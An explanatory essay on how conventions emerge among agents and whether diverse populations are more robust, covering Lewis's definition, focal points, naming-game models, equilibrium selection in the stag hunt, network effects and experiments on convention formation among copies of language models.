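# Emergent conventions and agent diversity: does a varied population make collective behaviour more robust?

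## What conventions, diversity and robustness mean

A convention is a pattern of behaviour that agents follow because they expect others to follow it, where another pattern would have served as well. Drivers keep to the right in the United States and to the left in Britain, and either rule works. An agent is anything that chooses actions in response to what it observes, such as a person, an ant, a robot, a simple program, or a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots, which learns to produce text from a very large amount of existing text). Agents can settle on a convention with nobody in charge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of prisoners of war who came to use a common currency, such as cigarettes.

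Groups that rely on conventions can break down when members drop out, make mistakes or push for a different convention, or when circumstances change. Whether a varied group survives these problems better than a uniform one, as many people expect, depends on how its members differ and on what goes wrong.

### Two drivers on a narrow road

Two cars approach each other on a road with no markings. Each driver can keep to their own left or right. If both make the same choice, they pass; otherwise, they collide. The table gives 1 for passing and 0 for colliding, with driver A's payoff first.

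| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A keeps right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose B keeps right. A then gets 1 by keeping right and 0 by keeping left, so A has no reason to switch from right to left. The same is true for B when A keeps right. Game theorists call this combination a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can do better by changing only its own action. Both drivers keeping left is also a Nash equilibrium, for the same reason. The other two combinations are not, because either driver could avoid the crash by switching sides.

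Nothing in the table favours one equilibrium over the other. A driver who thinks the other will keep right with probability p expects a payoff of p from the right and 1 − p from the left, and so should keep right whenever p is above one half. But the driver still needs a way to estimate p. In 1988 the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published a general theory of how rational players select an equilibrium. Their theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has each player choose at random in a symmetrical game like this one, so two drivers tossing fair coins would collide half the time.

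This is a coordination game, a situation in which each agent does best by matching what the others do and more than one match is possible. Agents can match even when they appear to be doing different things. In *Convention* (1969), which shaped most later work on the subject, the philosopher David Lewis gives the example of a dropped telephone call, where one person should ring back while the other waits. The two people do different things if their actions are described as "ring" and "wait", but Lewis observes that they do the same thing under the description "ring back if and only if you made the original call".

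The equilibria need not be equally good, either. If steering wheels on the left of the car made right-hand traffic worth 1.5, with left-hand traffic still worth 1, both would remain equilibria, but a driver should keep right whenever p exceeded 0.4. In one of Lewis's tables, an agent gets 3 if both agents choose the first option, but loses 26 if it chooses that option alone. The second option gives it 1 if the other agent also chooses it and 0 otherwise. The agent should therefore choose the first option only when it is more than 90 per cent sure that the other will too. Lewis treats the confidence an equilibrium requires as a measure of how hard it is to reach.

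### Lewis's definition

Lewis's full definition concerns a regularity R in the behaviour of a population P whose members keep finding themselves in some situation S. R is a convention if and only if five things are true, and are common knowledge in P, whenever members of P are in S:

1. All of them follow R.
2. Each expects the rest to follow R.
3. They rank the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way.
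4. If at least all but one follow R, each wants everyone to follow it.
5. There is a rival regularity R′, which nobody could follow at the same time as R, and if at least all but one followed R′, each would want everyone to follow that instead.

Common knowledge means everyone knows these things, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Lewis later relaxed the definition to allow occasional exceptions.

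Clause 4 requires more than a Nash equilibrium, in which no one wishes they had acted differently, because it also requires that no one wishes anyone else had. Lewis gives the example of partygoers who all dress alike, some of whom would enjoy having a few people dressed differently to sneer at. Nobody wants to change their own clothes, so the pattern is stable, but it is not a convention by his definition. Clause 5 makes arbitrariness part of the definition. Clause 3 matters for diversity because it requires agents' interests to be somewhat alike. Agents whose interests diverge sharply can reach a stable pattern, but Lewis would not call it a convention.

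According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics have attacked nearly every part of this account. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated people who believe that theirs is the only possible language; their speech is surely conventional, though they know of no R′. Ruth Millikan dropped the reasoning and counted as conventional any pattern that people copy largely because it is a precedent. Her version is easier to apply to ants and simple programs. For those, "expects" can only mean that the agent's choice depends on what others did when it met them. Even so, *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes the original account as still arguably the received view, while arguing that a single person can have conventions too, which coordinate her past and future selves.

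### Focal points

If the payoffs do not single out an equilibrium, agents need another way to settle on one. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would meet a friend in New York on a given day if the two could not communicate beforehand. Most answered noon at Grand Central Station. An option that stands out in this way is called a focal point. It does not have to be the best option, and Lewis notes that it could even be uniquely bad, so long as the agents notice what is unique about it and expect each other to notice.

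Precedent is the most common source of focal points, as when people return to where they last met. But people can interpret a precedent in more than one way. Suppose that yesterday I rang you, the line dropped, and I rang back. Today you ring me and the line drops again. Following yesterday's precedent could mean that I ring back, because I did so then, or that you do, because you made the original call. Lewis answers that people mostly notice the same analogies and ignore the rest. He says that subjects in Schelling's experiments likewise need to be alike in how much weight they give to different kinds of uniqueness.

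Philosophers disagree about how much focal points explain the choice of a convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Margaret Gilbert's objection that an option's standing out gives nobody a reason to choose it unless they already expect others to choose it. Brian Skyrms went further and argued, from models of populations that adapt over time, that chance can select a convention without any focal point. Robert Sugden replied that agents who learn from experience must still extend past patterns in the same way, which is itself a coordination problem. Sugden's reply seems right at least for agents that generalise, and it suggests that diversity may make coordination harder, because agents with different habits of mind may draw different lessons from the same history.

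### Conventions, norms and facts

A convention can hold without anybody enforcing it. A social norm, in the usual sense that Bicchieri (2014) starts from in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, is behaviour that a group approves or disapproves of and backs with sanctions such as gossip, ridicule or praise. A legal norm is an explicit rule that a state lays down. Moral norms differ from both conventions and social norms because people's allegiance to them does not depend on what others do. In Bicchieri's examples, people can reasonably excuse not paying their dues by saying that nobody else pays, but they cannot excuse murdering prisoners by pointing to what others do.

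The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) explains Bicchieri's distinction with two beliefs: an empirical expectation that others will do something, and a normative expectation that others think one ought to do it. Compliance with a social norm depends on both. The empirical expectation alone can be enough for people to drive on the settled side of the road, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Bicchieri's later book, *Norms in the Wild*.

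The boundary between conventions and norms is blurred, since people do reproach those who break conventions. Lewis thought that conventions tend to become norms for that reason. Gilbert answered that this tendency does not make enforcement part of what a convention is. The distinction is still useful in practice, because a norm has enforcers who react to deviators, whereas a bare convention deters deviation only through the deviator's own loss.

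Agreement on a fact also differs from a convention. Two astronomers who both report that Jupiter has moons agree because each has looked, and no other answer would have served as well. So consensus, the state in which every agent in a population uses the same option, is weak evidence of a convention. It can also come from shared evidence or from a common habit that people would keep whatever their neighbours did, such as brushing their teeth in the morning.

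Driving on the right fits the definition of a convention. Drivers could all keep to the left instead, as they did in Sweden before 1967, and each driver wants to match the others. Fines for driving on the wrong side don't change this, because Lewis argues that anyone who expected the other cars to be on the left would drive there too, even with a highway patrol.

A file format is a convention if people send each other documents in it because their colleagues' software opens it, and a different format would have done the same job. This holds even if the format they use is slightly worse. If everyone's software can open both formats, the coordination problem disappears, and though people may keep using the old format, they do so out of habit.

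A shared false belief is harder to classify. If everyone in a village wrongly believes that a bridge is unsafe and takes the long way round, the detour is not a convention, because each villager would avoid the bridge whatever the others did. The belief is not a convention either under Lewis's 1969 definition, which covers only actions. His wider 1975 definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out as six conditions, also covers regularities of belief, and the reason to conform can be a reason for believing something as well as for doing it. A villager who thinks the bridge unsafe only because the neighbours think so comes close to meeting this requirement. The common knowledge condition probably rules the case out, because once everybody knew that nobody had inspected the bridge, the neighbours' opinion would stop being evidence. The distinction matters because dissent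 from a convention can do harm, as when a lone driver on the wrong side of the road causes a crash, whereas a lone villager who tests the bridge corrects a mistake.

### What "emergent" and "self-organising" claim

A convention is emergent if it came out of the agents' interactions and their separate inclinations would not have produced it. A group is self-organising if its order came from each agent responding to what it encountered, without a leader or outside plan imposing it. The encyclopedia's entry on social norms compares them to a grammar, whose rules nobody designed. Neither term implies that the result is good, and the same entry lists harmful or inefficient norms that persist.

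Researchers can test whether a convention emerged by asking each agent, alone and beforehand, what it would choose. If a hundred drivers would each have chosen to drive on the right without ever seeing another car, their agreement did not emerge from interaction. Good studies of the naming game, a model in which randomly paired agents try to use the same word for a thing and remember what happened, include this check. It matters most when the agents are copies of one program, because they may share a favourite from the start.

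A convention can begin with an explicit agreement rather than emerge without one. Lewis describes four campers who keep searching the same ground for firewood and finally agree that Morgan will go north, Jones east, Owen south and Griffith west. Years pass and they forget the agreement. Thomas, who never heard of it, replaces Morgan. Each camper still goes in his own direction so that he has the ground to himself, and by then the practice is a convention.

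### How agents can differ

"Diversity" means differences among agents, but the term is of little use until someone specifies what differs. Agents may differ in their preferences, as when one camper likes the shade of the north side. Agents with the same preferences may differ in their decision rules and thresholds. For example, one driver changes sides after meeting a single car on the other side, and another only after meeting ten. Agents may also know different things and so make different errors, like walkers with different maps who get lost in different places. Their errors are correlated when they make mistakes on the same cases more often than chance would produce. Agents may have different skills or roles. They may also occupy different positions in a network, where a hub, an agent with far more connections than most, can pass on a habit or a fault to many others at once.

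A group can have one of these and lack the others. If four copies of one program go in the campers' four directions, they have different roles but identical knowledge, so all four share any error in the program's map. Despite their different roles, they are a homogeneous population, meaning a population of identical agents. A mixed population would need agents that differ in more than the roles they are given.

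### Robust to what?

Robustness is how well a group keeps working under a disturbance, and the term also means little unless the disturbance is specified. Most of the research concerns six kinds of disturbance.

| Disturbance | What happens | Example from traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Agents act or observe wrongly at random | A tired driver drifts across the road |
| Lost members | Some agents stop taking part | A bus driver falls ill |
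| Committed minority | Some agents always use one option, whatever they experience | A few drivers keep left on principle |
| Changed environment | The old pattern stops paying as well as it did | A new bridge joins the country to one that drives on the other side |
| Shared fault | One defect strikes many agents together | A software update sends every self-driving car to the wrong lane |
| Unfamiliar partner | An agent must work with one that learned another convention | A visitor arrives from Britain |

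Suppose a delivery firm has 80 parcels to deliver and six couriers, who can each carry 20 a day. All six know every street and use the same map. If two fall ill, the other four can still deliver all 80 parcels. But if the map shows a closed bridge as open, and every route from the depot crosses it, nobody delivers anything. A rival firm gives each courier a separate district and lets each keep a private map. A wrong map then stops only one of the six rounds, but when a courier is sick, nobody else knows that courier's district. The first firm is robust to lost members but fragile to a shared fault, while the opposite is true of the rival. The different maps protect the rival and the separate districts expose it, so a firm whose couriers had different maps but all knew the whole town would cope with both problems.

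Robustness depends on the task as much as on the agents. In the driving game, if a share e of drivers strays to the left at random, a driver who keeps right still passes safely in 1 − e of meetings, and keeping right remains the better choice until e reaches one half. By contrast, Lewis invents a scheme in which a millionaire will divide his fortune among a thousand men if each sends him $10, but will keep whatever arrives if even one does not. If each man independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of paying, then each faces a chance of 0.999 to the power 999, or about 37 per cent, that the other 999 will all pay. Because the scheme needs every man to pay, no mix of personalities among them would make it robust.

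A convention's survival is also different from the group's success. The two usually go together when the disturbance is noise or a stubborn minority, but they can conflict when the environment changes. The country with the new bridge may need to switch to the other side of the road, and whatever made the old convention hard to dislodge would make that switch harder.

### The argument for diversity

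The case for a varied population is usually made in a sentence or two. Written out, it needs four premises:

1. Different agents fail in different circumstances.
2. The group combines its members' contributions, or replaces members that fail, so that one agent's failure does not become the group's.
3. The differences last while the members interact.
4. The differences cost less, in coordination and in average quality, than they save.

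If all four hold, a diverse group is more robust than a uniform one. Each can fail separately.

Premise 1 concerns diversity in knowledge and errors, or in skills. Other kinds of diversity do not establish it, because agents with different tastes but the same blind spot fail together. The premise must also hold for the disturbance in question. For example, couriers with different maps may all be unable to understand a visitor who speaks another language.

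People often leave premise 2 unstated, and without it the first premise can count against diversity. In Rousseau's stag hunt, which Lewis borrows, the hunters catch the stag only if nobody deserts. If four hunters are each unfit to hunt one day in ten, the group loses one day in ten when they are all unfit on the same days, and four days in ten when they are unfit on different days. If the same four were lookouts, any one of whom could raise the alarm, the camp would be unguarded one day in ten when they were all unfit on the same days, and never when they were unfit on different days. The agents are equally diverse in both jobs, but diversity has opposite effects because the hunt needs all four of them and the watch needs only one.

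Premise 3 is in tension with the idea of a convention, which is a way of behaving alike. Drivers who agree on a side of the road can still disagree about everything else, so the loss of diversity need not spread beyond the convention. It might spread if the agents learn from each other's answers as well as matching each other's actions.

As for premise 4, diversity can make coordination harder and lower average quality. People in Schelling's experiment found each other at Grand Central because they were alike enough to think of the same place. A group that recruits members who would think of somewhere else has to compensate with communication, practice or rules. Quality falls if a firm could fill all six courier positions with copies of the best courier in town, as it could with a program, because any different courier it takes on is then a worse one. The firm gains from a mixed team only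 if the extra parcels delivered on bad days outnumber the extra parcels dropped on ordinary ones.

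## How a convention arises among similar agents, and which one wins

Two kinds of model show how agents that all follow the same rule can end up with one convention. In naming games, every option is equally good, and the group has to drop all but one. In the other kind, which economists developed in the early 1990s, the options have different payoffs, and the aim is to predict which convention a group that occasionally makes mistakes will follow most of the time. In both kinds, the agents have the same tastes and skills and differ only in what they remember, because they have met different partners.

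### The minimal naming game

In 1995 Luc Steels, an AI researcher, published a game in which artificial agents had to build a vocabulary from nothing. According to the review *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007), each agent made up its own words and had to match them to the others' words through repeated conversations. Early versions used agents that had bodies and could see the objects around them. In these versions, according to *Diversity, competition, extinction* (2010), one agent picked out an object and named it, and a game succeeded when both agents used the same word.

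In 2006 a team that included Steels cut the game down to almost nothing. The agents of Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues, in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, start with empty memories and a single object to name. They then repeat four steps:

1. Two agents meet at random. One speaks and the other listens.
2. The speaker picks at random one of the words it remembers for the object. If it remembers none, it invents one.
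3. If the hearer does not know the word, it adds the word to its memory.
4. If the hearer does know the word, both agents delete every other word and keep only that one.

The agents can tell whether a game succeeded, for instance because the hearer hands over the right object. They don't keep a record of how well each word has worked or try to choose the best one. The model also assumes there are so many possible words that no two agents ever invent the same one.

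Here is one way the game can go with four agents.

| Game | What happens | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana invents "bola" and says it to Ben | bola | bola | none | none |
| 2 | Cleo invents "kip" and says it to Dev | bola | bola | kip | kip |
| 3 | Ben says "bola" to Cleo, who does not know it | bola | bola | kip, bola | kip |
| 4 | Dev says "kip" to Ana, who does not know it | bola, kip | bola | kip, bola | kip |
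| 5 | Ana picks "bola" and says it to Cleo, who knows it | bola | bola | bola | kip |
| 6 | Dev says "kip" to Ben, who does not know it | bola | bola, kip | bola | kip |
| 7 | Cleo says "bola" to Dev, who does not know it | bola | bola, kip | bola | kip, bola |
| 8 | Ben picks "bola" and says it to Dev, who knows it | bola | bola | bola | bola |

After game 4, three agents know each word. Ana could just as easily have said "kip" in game 5. She and Cleo would then have forgotten "bola", and Ben would have been the only agent who still knew it. Game 8 could also have gone the other way, leaving two agents with each word and either word still able to win.

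Some word is certain to win eventually. Whatever words the agents remember, one agent could by chance be the speaker in every game for a while and say the same word twice to each of the others. The first time teaches the hearer the word if necessary, and the second removes any competing words. With N agents, this takes at most 2(N − 1) games, or six for the four agents above. If such a run has probability p, the chance that the group still disagrees after k stretches of that length is at most (1 − p)^k, which approaches zero as k grows. This proof applies only if every agent is willing to delete words, which members of committed minorities are not. It also gives no useful estimate of how long agreement takes, because p is tiny in any sizeable group.

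### Why a small lead grows

A popular word tends to pull ahead even though the rules don't favour popular words. The reason is easiest to see once only two words remain. Let a be the share of agents who know only "bola", b the share who know only "kip", and c the share who know both.

Most kinds of meeting favour neither word on average. When a "bola" agent meets a "kip" agent, the hearer learns the speaker's word, but either agent is equally likely to speak. When two agents who know both words meet, they both drop the same one, chosen at random. When an agent with both words speaks to an agent with one, the possible gain and loss cancel out. The exception is when an agent with one word speaks to an agent with both, because the hearer then drops the other word. If a, b and c are the shares of agents who know only "bola", only "kip" and both, this favours "bola" in a share a × c of games and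 "kip" in a share b × c. The lead of "bola" over "kip" therefore changes by c(a − b) agents per game on average, so it grows in proportion to its own size.

If 390 of a thousand agents know only "bola", 370 know only "kip" and 240 know both, "bola" leads by 20. Over the next thousand games that lead grows by about a quarter on average, but chance alone shifts it up or down by about 30, so "kip" still wins about one time in three. If the lead were 200, "kip" would almost never win.

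The same thing happens when many words are in circulation. According to Baronchelli and colleagues, a game played with the most popular word is the most likely to succeed, and after each success the two players delete less popular words from their memories.

### Memory and time in larger groups

In the opening games most agents have not yet met anyone, so each game adds one new word to circulation and two entries to the group's total memory. The number of distinct words peaks at about N/2 on average. After that the agents mostly learn each other's words without agreeing, because a hearer seldom knows the word the speaker has picked.

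A rough calculation estimates the peak memory load. If the average agent remembers m of the N/2 words in circulation, the hearer knows the speaker's word with probability about 2m/N. A failed game adds one word to the group's total, and a successful game removes about 2m. At the peak these effects balance, so 1 ≈ 2m × 2m/N, and m is about half the square root of N. For a thousand agents, that is about 16 words each. The group's total memory therefore peaks at a level proportional to N to the power 1.5. The estimate treats the agents' memories as unrelated, which is not quite true, but the team's simulations gave the same scaling.

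The number of games needed for consensus grows at the same rate. Because each game involves two agents, the number of games per agent grows only as the square root of N. A group 100 times larger needs 1,000 times as many games, but each agent plays only ten times as many and needs room for ten times as many words. Because of this modest growth, the team thought the method could work for very large groups of robots or programs.

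Agreement also comes more suddenly in larger groups. The switch from mostly failed to mostly successful games takes a number of games proportional to N to the power 1.25, which is a smaller share of the total time as the group grows. In a group 10,000 times larger, that share is a tenth as large. Someone tracking only the success rate of a large group would see very little progress for a long time, then near-complete agreement. The team compares this to new words in human languages, such as "greenwash", which tend to spread slowly alongside competing words until nearly everyone uses the same one.

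### Why neighbours form dialects

These results are for a well-mixed population, in which each agent is equally likely to meet any other. If the agents are instead arranged in a ring and talk only to those nearby, neighbours meet repeatedly and agree early, so early interactions succeed more often than in a well-mixed population. Each stretch of the ring settles on its own word.

Progress then slows at the borders. An agent between a "bola" region and a "kip" region hears both words about equally often, so neither word has a lead that could grow. The border drifts at random. A region disappears only when its two borders happen to meet, which takes a long time for a large region. Physicists call this gradual merging of regions coarsening.

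### Testing the naming game on people

Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, tried the game on volunteers recruited over the web. In each round the software paired players and showed both partners a picture of a face, the same one throughout the session. Each had 20 seconds to type a name for it. A match earned each player $0.50 and a mismatch cost each $0.25, though no player's total could fall below zero. There was no reward for agreement across the whole group. After each round, players saw their partner's answer and their own running total, then moved on to a new partner. They did not know how many people were playing, how many they might meet or whom they were meeting.

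The main comparison used groups of 24 and 48 on three networks. In one, players were arranged in a ring and met only the two nearest people on each side. In another, each player had four partners chosen at random. In the third, anyone could meet anyone. One more session put 96 people in a mixed group.

Some ring groups of 24 matched half the time by round 4, well ahead of the mixed groups. But they never matched more than 75 per cent of the time, and after 25 rounds several local names were still in use. The random networks also failed to agree, because players with only four partners kept meeting the same people. In the mixed groups of 24, more than 60 per cent of players were using one name by round 12, and it reached everyone between rounds 20 and 22. Across all group sizes, the most popular name reached on average 30 per cent of players in the rings, 33 per cent in the random networks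 and 96 per cent in the mixed groups.

In every session where players typed names freely, they entered more different names than there were players, which counts against the idea that they brought an obvious shared favourite with them rather than creating the convention. Centola and Baronchelli got the same results in sessions where players chose from ten popular girls' names, listed in a different random order for each player.

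The evidence that mixing produced agreement is strong for an experiment with only 13 main sessions, since no ring or random network came close. The evidence is weaker on what happens over longer periods, because sessions lasted only about 25 to 40 rounds and the model implies that a ring would agree eventually. The largest group agreed in about as many rounds as the smallest ones, although square-root growth would predict twice as many rounds for four times the people. People may do better than the minimal agents, since they can use cleverer rules, but one session can't show whether they do. In an essay also called *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, Baronchelli (2026) recalls that groups of language models reach shared conventions in a related game too.

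Centola and Baronchelli point out that their result contrasts with earlier theory, in which sparse local networks could speed up convergence. That theory dealt with two options that had different payoffs.

### A stag hunt with a safe alternative

With different payoffs, the stag hunt gives each hunter a safe option. If both hunt the stag, they get 4 each, but a hunter who goes after it alone gets 0. A hunter who hunts hare gets 3, whatever the other does.

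| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| A hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Hunting stag together and hunting hare together are both Nash equilibria. If a share p of the population hunts stag, a stag hunter expects 4p, so stag is the better choice only when p is above three quarters. The stag convention is better for everyone, so game theorists call it payoff dominant. Hare is risk dominant, meaning it is the better choice for someone who thinks the other hunter is equally likely to hunt either.

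In 1993 the economist Peyton Young proposed a model called adaptive play, which Bokrantz (2010) explains step by step in *Nash equilibrium selection by convention*. In each period, two agents from a large population play the game. Each looks at a random sample of k of the last m plays, which is all it knows about the other agents, and chooses the best reply to that sample.

If nobody makes mistakes and the samples are small enough compared with the memory, the population must settle into one equilibrium or the other. Once everyone has hunted hare for m periods in a row, all the samples contain only hare, so everyone keeps hunting hare. The same is true of stag. Which convention wins depends on early history, and an early run of stag hunts makes the stag convention more likely.

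### Counting the mistakes

Young then let each agent choose the wrong action now and then. A convention can no longer last forever, because enough mistakes close together will overturn it. Each convention's stability therefore depends on how many mistakes are needed to overturn it.

If agents sample 10 of the last 30 plays, three mistakes are enough to start a switch from the stag convention to hare. An agent whose sample happens to include all three sees seven stags and three hares, so it expects 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 from stag, which is less than the 3 from hare, and it plays hare. Other agents can then sample that play, and by chance hare can spread until it fills the whole memory. Switching from hare to stag takes eight mistakes, because an agent expects only 2.8 from stag if it sees seven stags in its sample, but 3.2 if it sees eight.

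If each mistake has a small probability e, the chance of leaving stag is proportional to e³ and the chance of leaving hare is proportional to e⁸. Each time mistakes become ten times rarer, the ratio of time the population spends in hare to time in stag rises about 100,000-fold. As e approaches zero, the share of time spent in hare approaches 100%. An outcome that keeps a positive share of the time in this limit is called stochastically stable. Here that outcome is hare, which gives the hunters a quarter less food than stag.

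Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob published a parallel model in the same year. Their agents respond to what the whole population is doing now, whereas Young's respond to a sample of past choices. *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) explains why both models select the risk-dominant option in games with two agents and two options. Less than half the population has to shift for that option to take over, while more than half has to shift for the group to leave it. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) still uses this reasoning, finding the stable outcome for agents with a different attitude to risk by comparing how hard it is to leave each convention.

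The selected convention can be the better one. In the driving game with steering wheels on the left, keeping right is both payoff dominant and risk dominant, so mistakes favour it. The worse convention can win when choosing the better one requires more confidence that others will choose it too.

Private convenience can have the same effect. *The Diffusion of Innovations in Social Networks* (Young, 2016) gives an example with two types of computer. Type A is easier to use and is worth 8 to its owner on its own, plus 1 for each neighbour who also has it. Type B is worth nothing on its own but 4 for each neighbour who has it. With four neighbours each, people get 12 if everyone owns A and 16 if everyone owns B. But an owner of B gains by switching to A once two neighbours have A, while an owner of A gains by switching only once three have B, so in the long run most people own A.

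### Does it matter what kind of mistakes people make?

The counting treats every mistake as equally likely, and critics have challenged this assumption. Weidenholzer reports James Bergin and Barton Lipman's result that the prediction depends on the mistake rates the model assumes. Suppose that hunters in the hare convention err one time in 20, but that hunters in the richer stag convention are more careful and err only one time in 8,000. Three mistakes at the lower rate are less likely than eight at the higher rate, so stag becomes the harder convention to leave. Finding out whether people are more careful when things are going well would take evidence about their behaviour, which the model doesn't provide.

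Small changes to how agents use memory can also affect which convention wins. Bokrantz describes a version by Sjaak Hurkens in which an agent can draw the same past play into its sample several times, so one mistake can look like three or eight. Since a single mistake may be enough to leave either convention, the population keeps spending some of its time in each, however rare mistakes become. Risk dominance therefore seems a good first guess at which convention wins, but not a general rule. It holds when mistakes are about equally common in both conventions and each mistake counts once.

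### The wait can be absurdly long

A more practical objection is that the predicted switch may never happen. Suppose that every hunter can meet every other, that all reconsider each day based on what the others did the day before, and that each has an independent 1 in 20 chance of making a mistake on any day. Starting from the stag convention, a group of 20 will switch to hare once five hunters make a mistake on the same day, because each of the 15 still hunting stag then sees only 14 of the 19 others doing so. Switching back to stag would take 16 simultaneous mistakes. The table gives the average wait for the switch from stag to hare.

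| Hunters | Same-day mistakes needed to leave stag | Same-day mistakes needed to leave hare | Average wait to leave stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 16 | a little over a year |
| 40 | 10 | 31 | about 130 years |
| 100 | 25 | 76 | about 150 million years |
| 200 | 50 | 151 | about 10^18 years |

The fact that hare is favoured in the long run hardly matters except in the smallest groups. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, concluded that history largely determines play in large populations with uniform matching. *Experience-weighted attraction learning in network coordination games* (2023) notes that stochastic stability describes long-term behaviour as noise vanishes, whatever the starting point. The prediction is therefore sharpest when mistakes are very rare, but rarer mistakes also mean that the population takes longer to reach the predicted convention.

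The table also shows that a large, well-mixed group of identical agents is extremely robust to independent random mistakes, even without diversity. But the group's size protects the hare convention as well as the stag convention.

### Local contact speeds up the switch

Ellison addressed the problem of waiting by changing who meets whom. In this version, the hundred hunters stand in a ring and each hunts only with the neighbour on either side. A hunter goes after stag only if both neighbours did so the day before, because one out of two is below the three quarters needed to make stag worthwhile.

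If two adjacent hunters err on the same day, each sees the other hunting hare and keeps hunting hare. The hunters on either side of them now have one neighbour hunting hare, so they switch too. Hare spreads by two hunters a day and covers the ring in about seven weeks. There are 100 adjacent pairs, and each has a one in 400 chance of erring together on a given day, so on average a pair appears every four days. The ring therefore switches in about two months, while the mixed group would take about 150 million years. A bigger ring takes no longer, because pairs start in more places.

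Stag hunting cannot spread back in the same way. The hunters at the two ends of a run of stag hunters each have a neighbour who hunts hare, so they switch to hare and the run shrinks.

This explains the contrast that Centola and Baronchelli noticed. On a ring, neither of two equally good names tends to displace the other at their border, so the regions last. Where stag and hare meet, hare always spreads into the stag region, and a sparse network gives it many small places to start. Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, found the same pattern more generally. When there are two options, the risk-dominant one spreads slowly through highly connected networks and quickly through sparse ones laid out like a line or a grid.

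Most real networks are neither rings nor complete mixtures. Young's test for them is whether people belong to small, close-knit groups. For any set of members within a group, he counts the links between the set and the whole group, counting each link inside the set once, and divides by the sum of the link counts of the set's members. The lowest ratio for any such set measures how well the group can resist outside influence. A run of k neighbours on a ring scores (k − 1)/2k, which approaches one half as the run gets longer. A block of four people on a square grid scores only a quarter, because it has four internal links and its members' link counts add up to 16. Blocks like that can adopt the new behaviour and then lose it from the edges. Young proved that if everyone belongs to a group of limited size that scores close enough to one half, the expected wait has an upper limit that does not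 depend on population size. The theorem assumes that people have no private preference between the options and that they make a mistake less often the more they would lose by it.

Weidenholzer argues that local contact also answers the objection about the kind of mistake, at least in large enough populations, because an option that can spread from a small cluster does not need many agents to make mistakes at once. This defence is limited, because games with three or more options may have no option that is a best reply whenever at least half of one's partners choose it. Local and mixed models can then predict different conventions, so fast convergence in local models does not support the predictions of mixed models.

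### Agents that copy or move away

All the hunters so far work out a best reply. Hunters who instead copy whoever did best can end up with the better convention. Suppose everyone hunts hare and two hunters try stag by mistake. If they happen to be paired, they get 4 each while everyone else gets 3, and the next day everybody copies them. In a stag population, a few hunters who stray to hare get 3, while any pair still hunting stag together gets 4, so the strays copy them and return to stag. Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo showed in 1996 that this kind of imitation selects the payoff-dominant convention when players meet at random. *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (2021) reports that on a ring, noisy best replies lead to the risk-dominant outcome, while some imitation rules favour the payoff-dominant one.

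Agents that choose a best reply take account of the risk of hunting stag alone, whereas copiers look only at the hunters with the highest payoffs. A population of copiers is therefore better at finding good conventions in this game, but its members ignore a real risk.

Stag hunting can also spread when agents are able to move. Weidenholzer describes models in which agents choose where to play as well as what to play. When a neighbour takes up hare, a stag hunter can move instead of switching to hare, and the places where people hunt hare gradually empty. This works only if people are free to leave. In a version by Ahmed Anwar, not everyone can move to the place they prefer, and those left behind may keep hunting hare while the others hunt stag elsewhere.

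## Conventions among copies of one language model

The agents in the naming game and in adaptive play follow rules that a researcher wrote. A language model chooses according to tendencies it learned in training, which researchers can discover only by testing it. Copies of one model, like the simple agents, differ only in their memories, so they all share any tendency in how they respond to those memories.

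### The naming game with 24 copies

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran the game with groups of 24 copies, using ten letters instead of the invented words. They tested Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which much stronger models have since replaced.

In each game, two randomly chosen agents simultaneously picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. There was no reward for agreement across the whole group. Before choosing, each agent received a prompt with the rules, an instruction to maximise its own points, the letters in a new random order, and a record of its last five games. The prompt described a game between two players and did not mention a population or a change of partner.

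Matches were rare at first, and then one letter quickly took over. For three of the four models, groups agreed by about round 15. Groups of Llama 2, the weakest model, took longer. Groups of 200 agreed in about as many rounds as groups of 24, and a group could still agree with 26 letters to choose from.

### A bias that no single agent has

Over many runs, some letters won far more often than others, although all were equally good. When agents could pick any letter of the alphabet, the group always settled on A, because nearly every agent picked A in its first game. With the ten-letter list, which left out A, Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant preference in their first choices, yet their groups still favoured particular letters. This is collective bias, a population's tendency to settle on one option more often than its members' individual first choices would suggest.

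To find where the bias came from, Ashery and colleagues cut the list to two letters, Q and M. None of the four models had a detectable first preference between them, and groups of all four still favoured one. The team then measured how Llama 3.1 responds to each short history:

1. In its first game, an agent picks M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is within chance of an even split.
2. In its second game, it almost always repeats a letter that matched, and after a mismatch it switches to its partner's letter 97 per cent of the time. Overall it picks M 48.7 per cent of the time, so if anything it now leans towards Q.
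3. In its third game, it picks M 56.3 per cent of the time.

The table shows the change in the third game. Each row pairs a history with the same history after Q and M are swapped. The percentages in a row would be equal if the agent treated the two letters alike.

| First two games | Plays M next | Same games, letters swapped | Plays Q next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Played M, met Q; played Q, met M | 84.8% | Played Q, met M; played M, met Q | 45.1% |
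| Both played Q; played Q, met M | 93.6% | Both played M; played M, met Q | 84.1% |
| Played Q, met M; both played M | 100% | Played M, met Q; both played Q | 99.6% |
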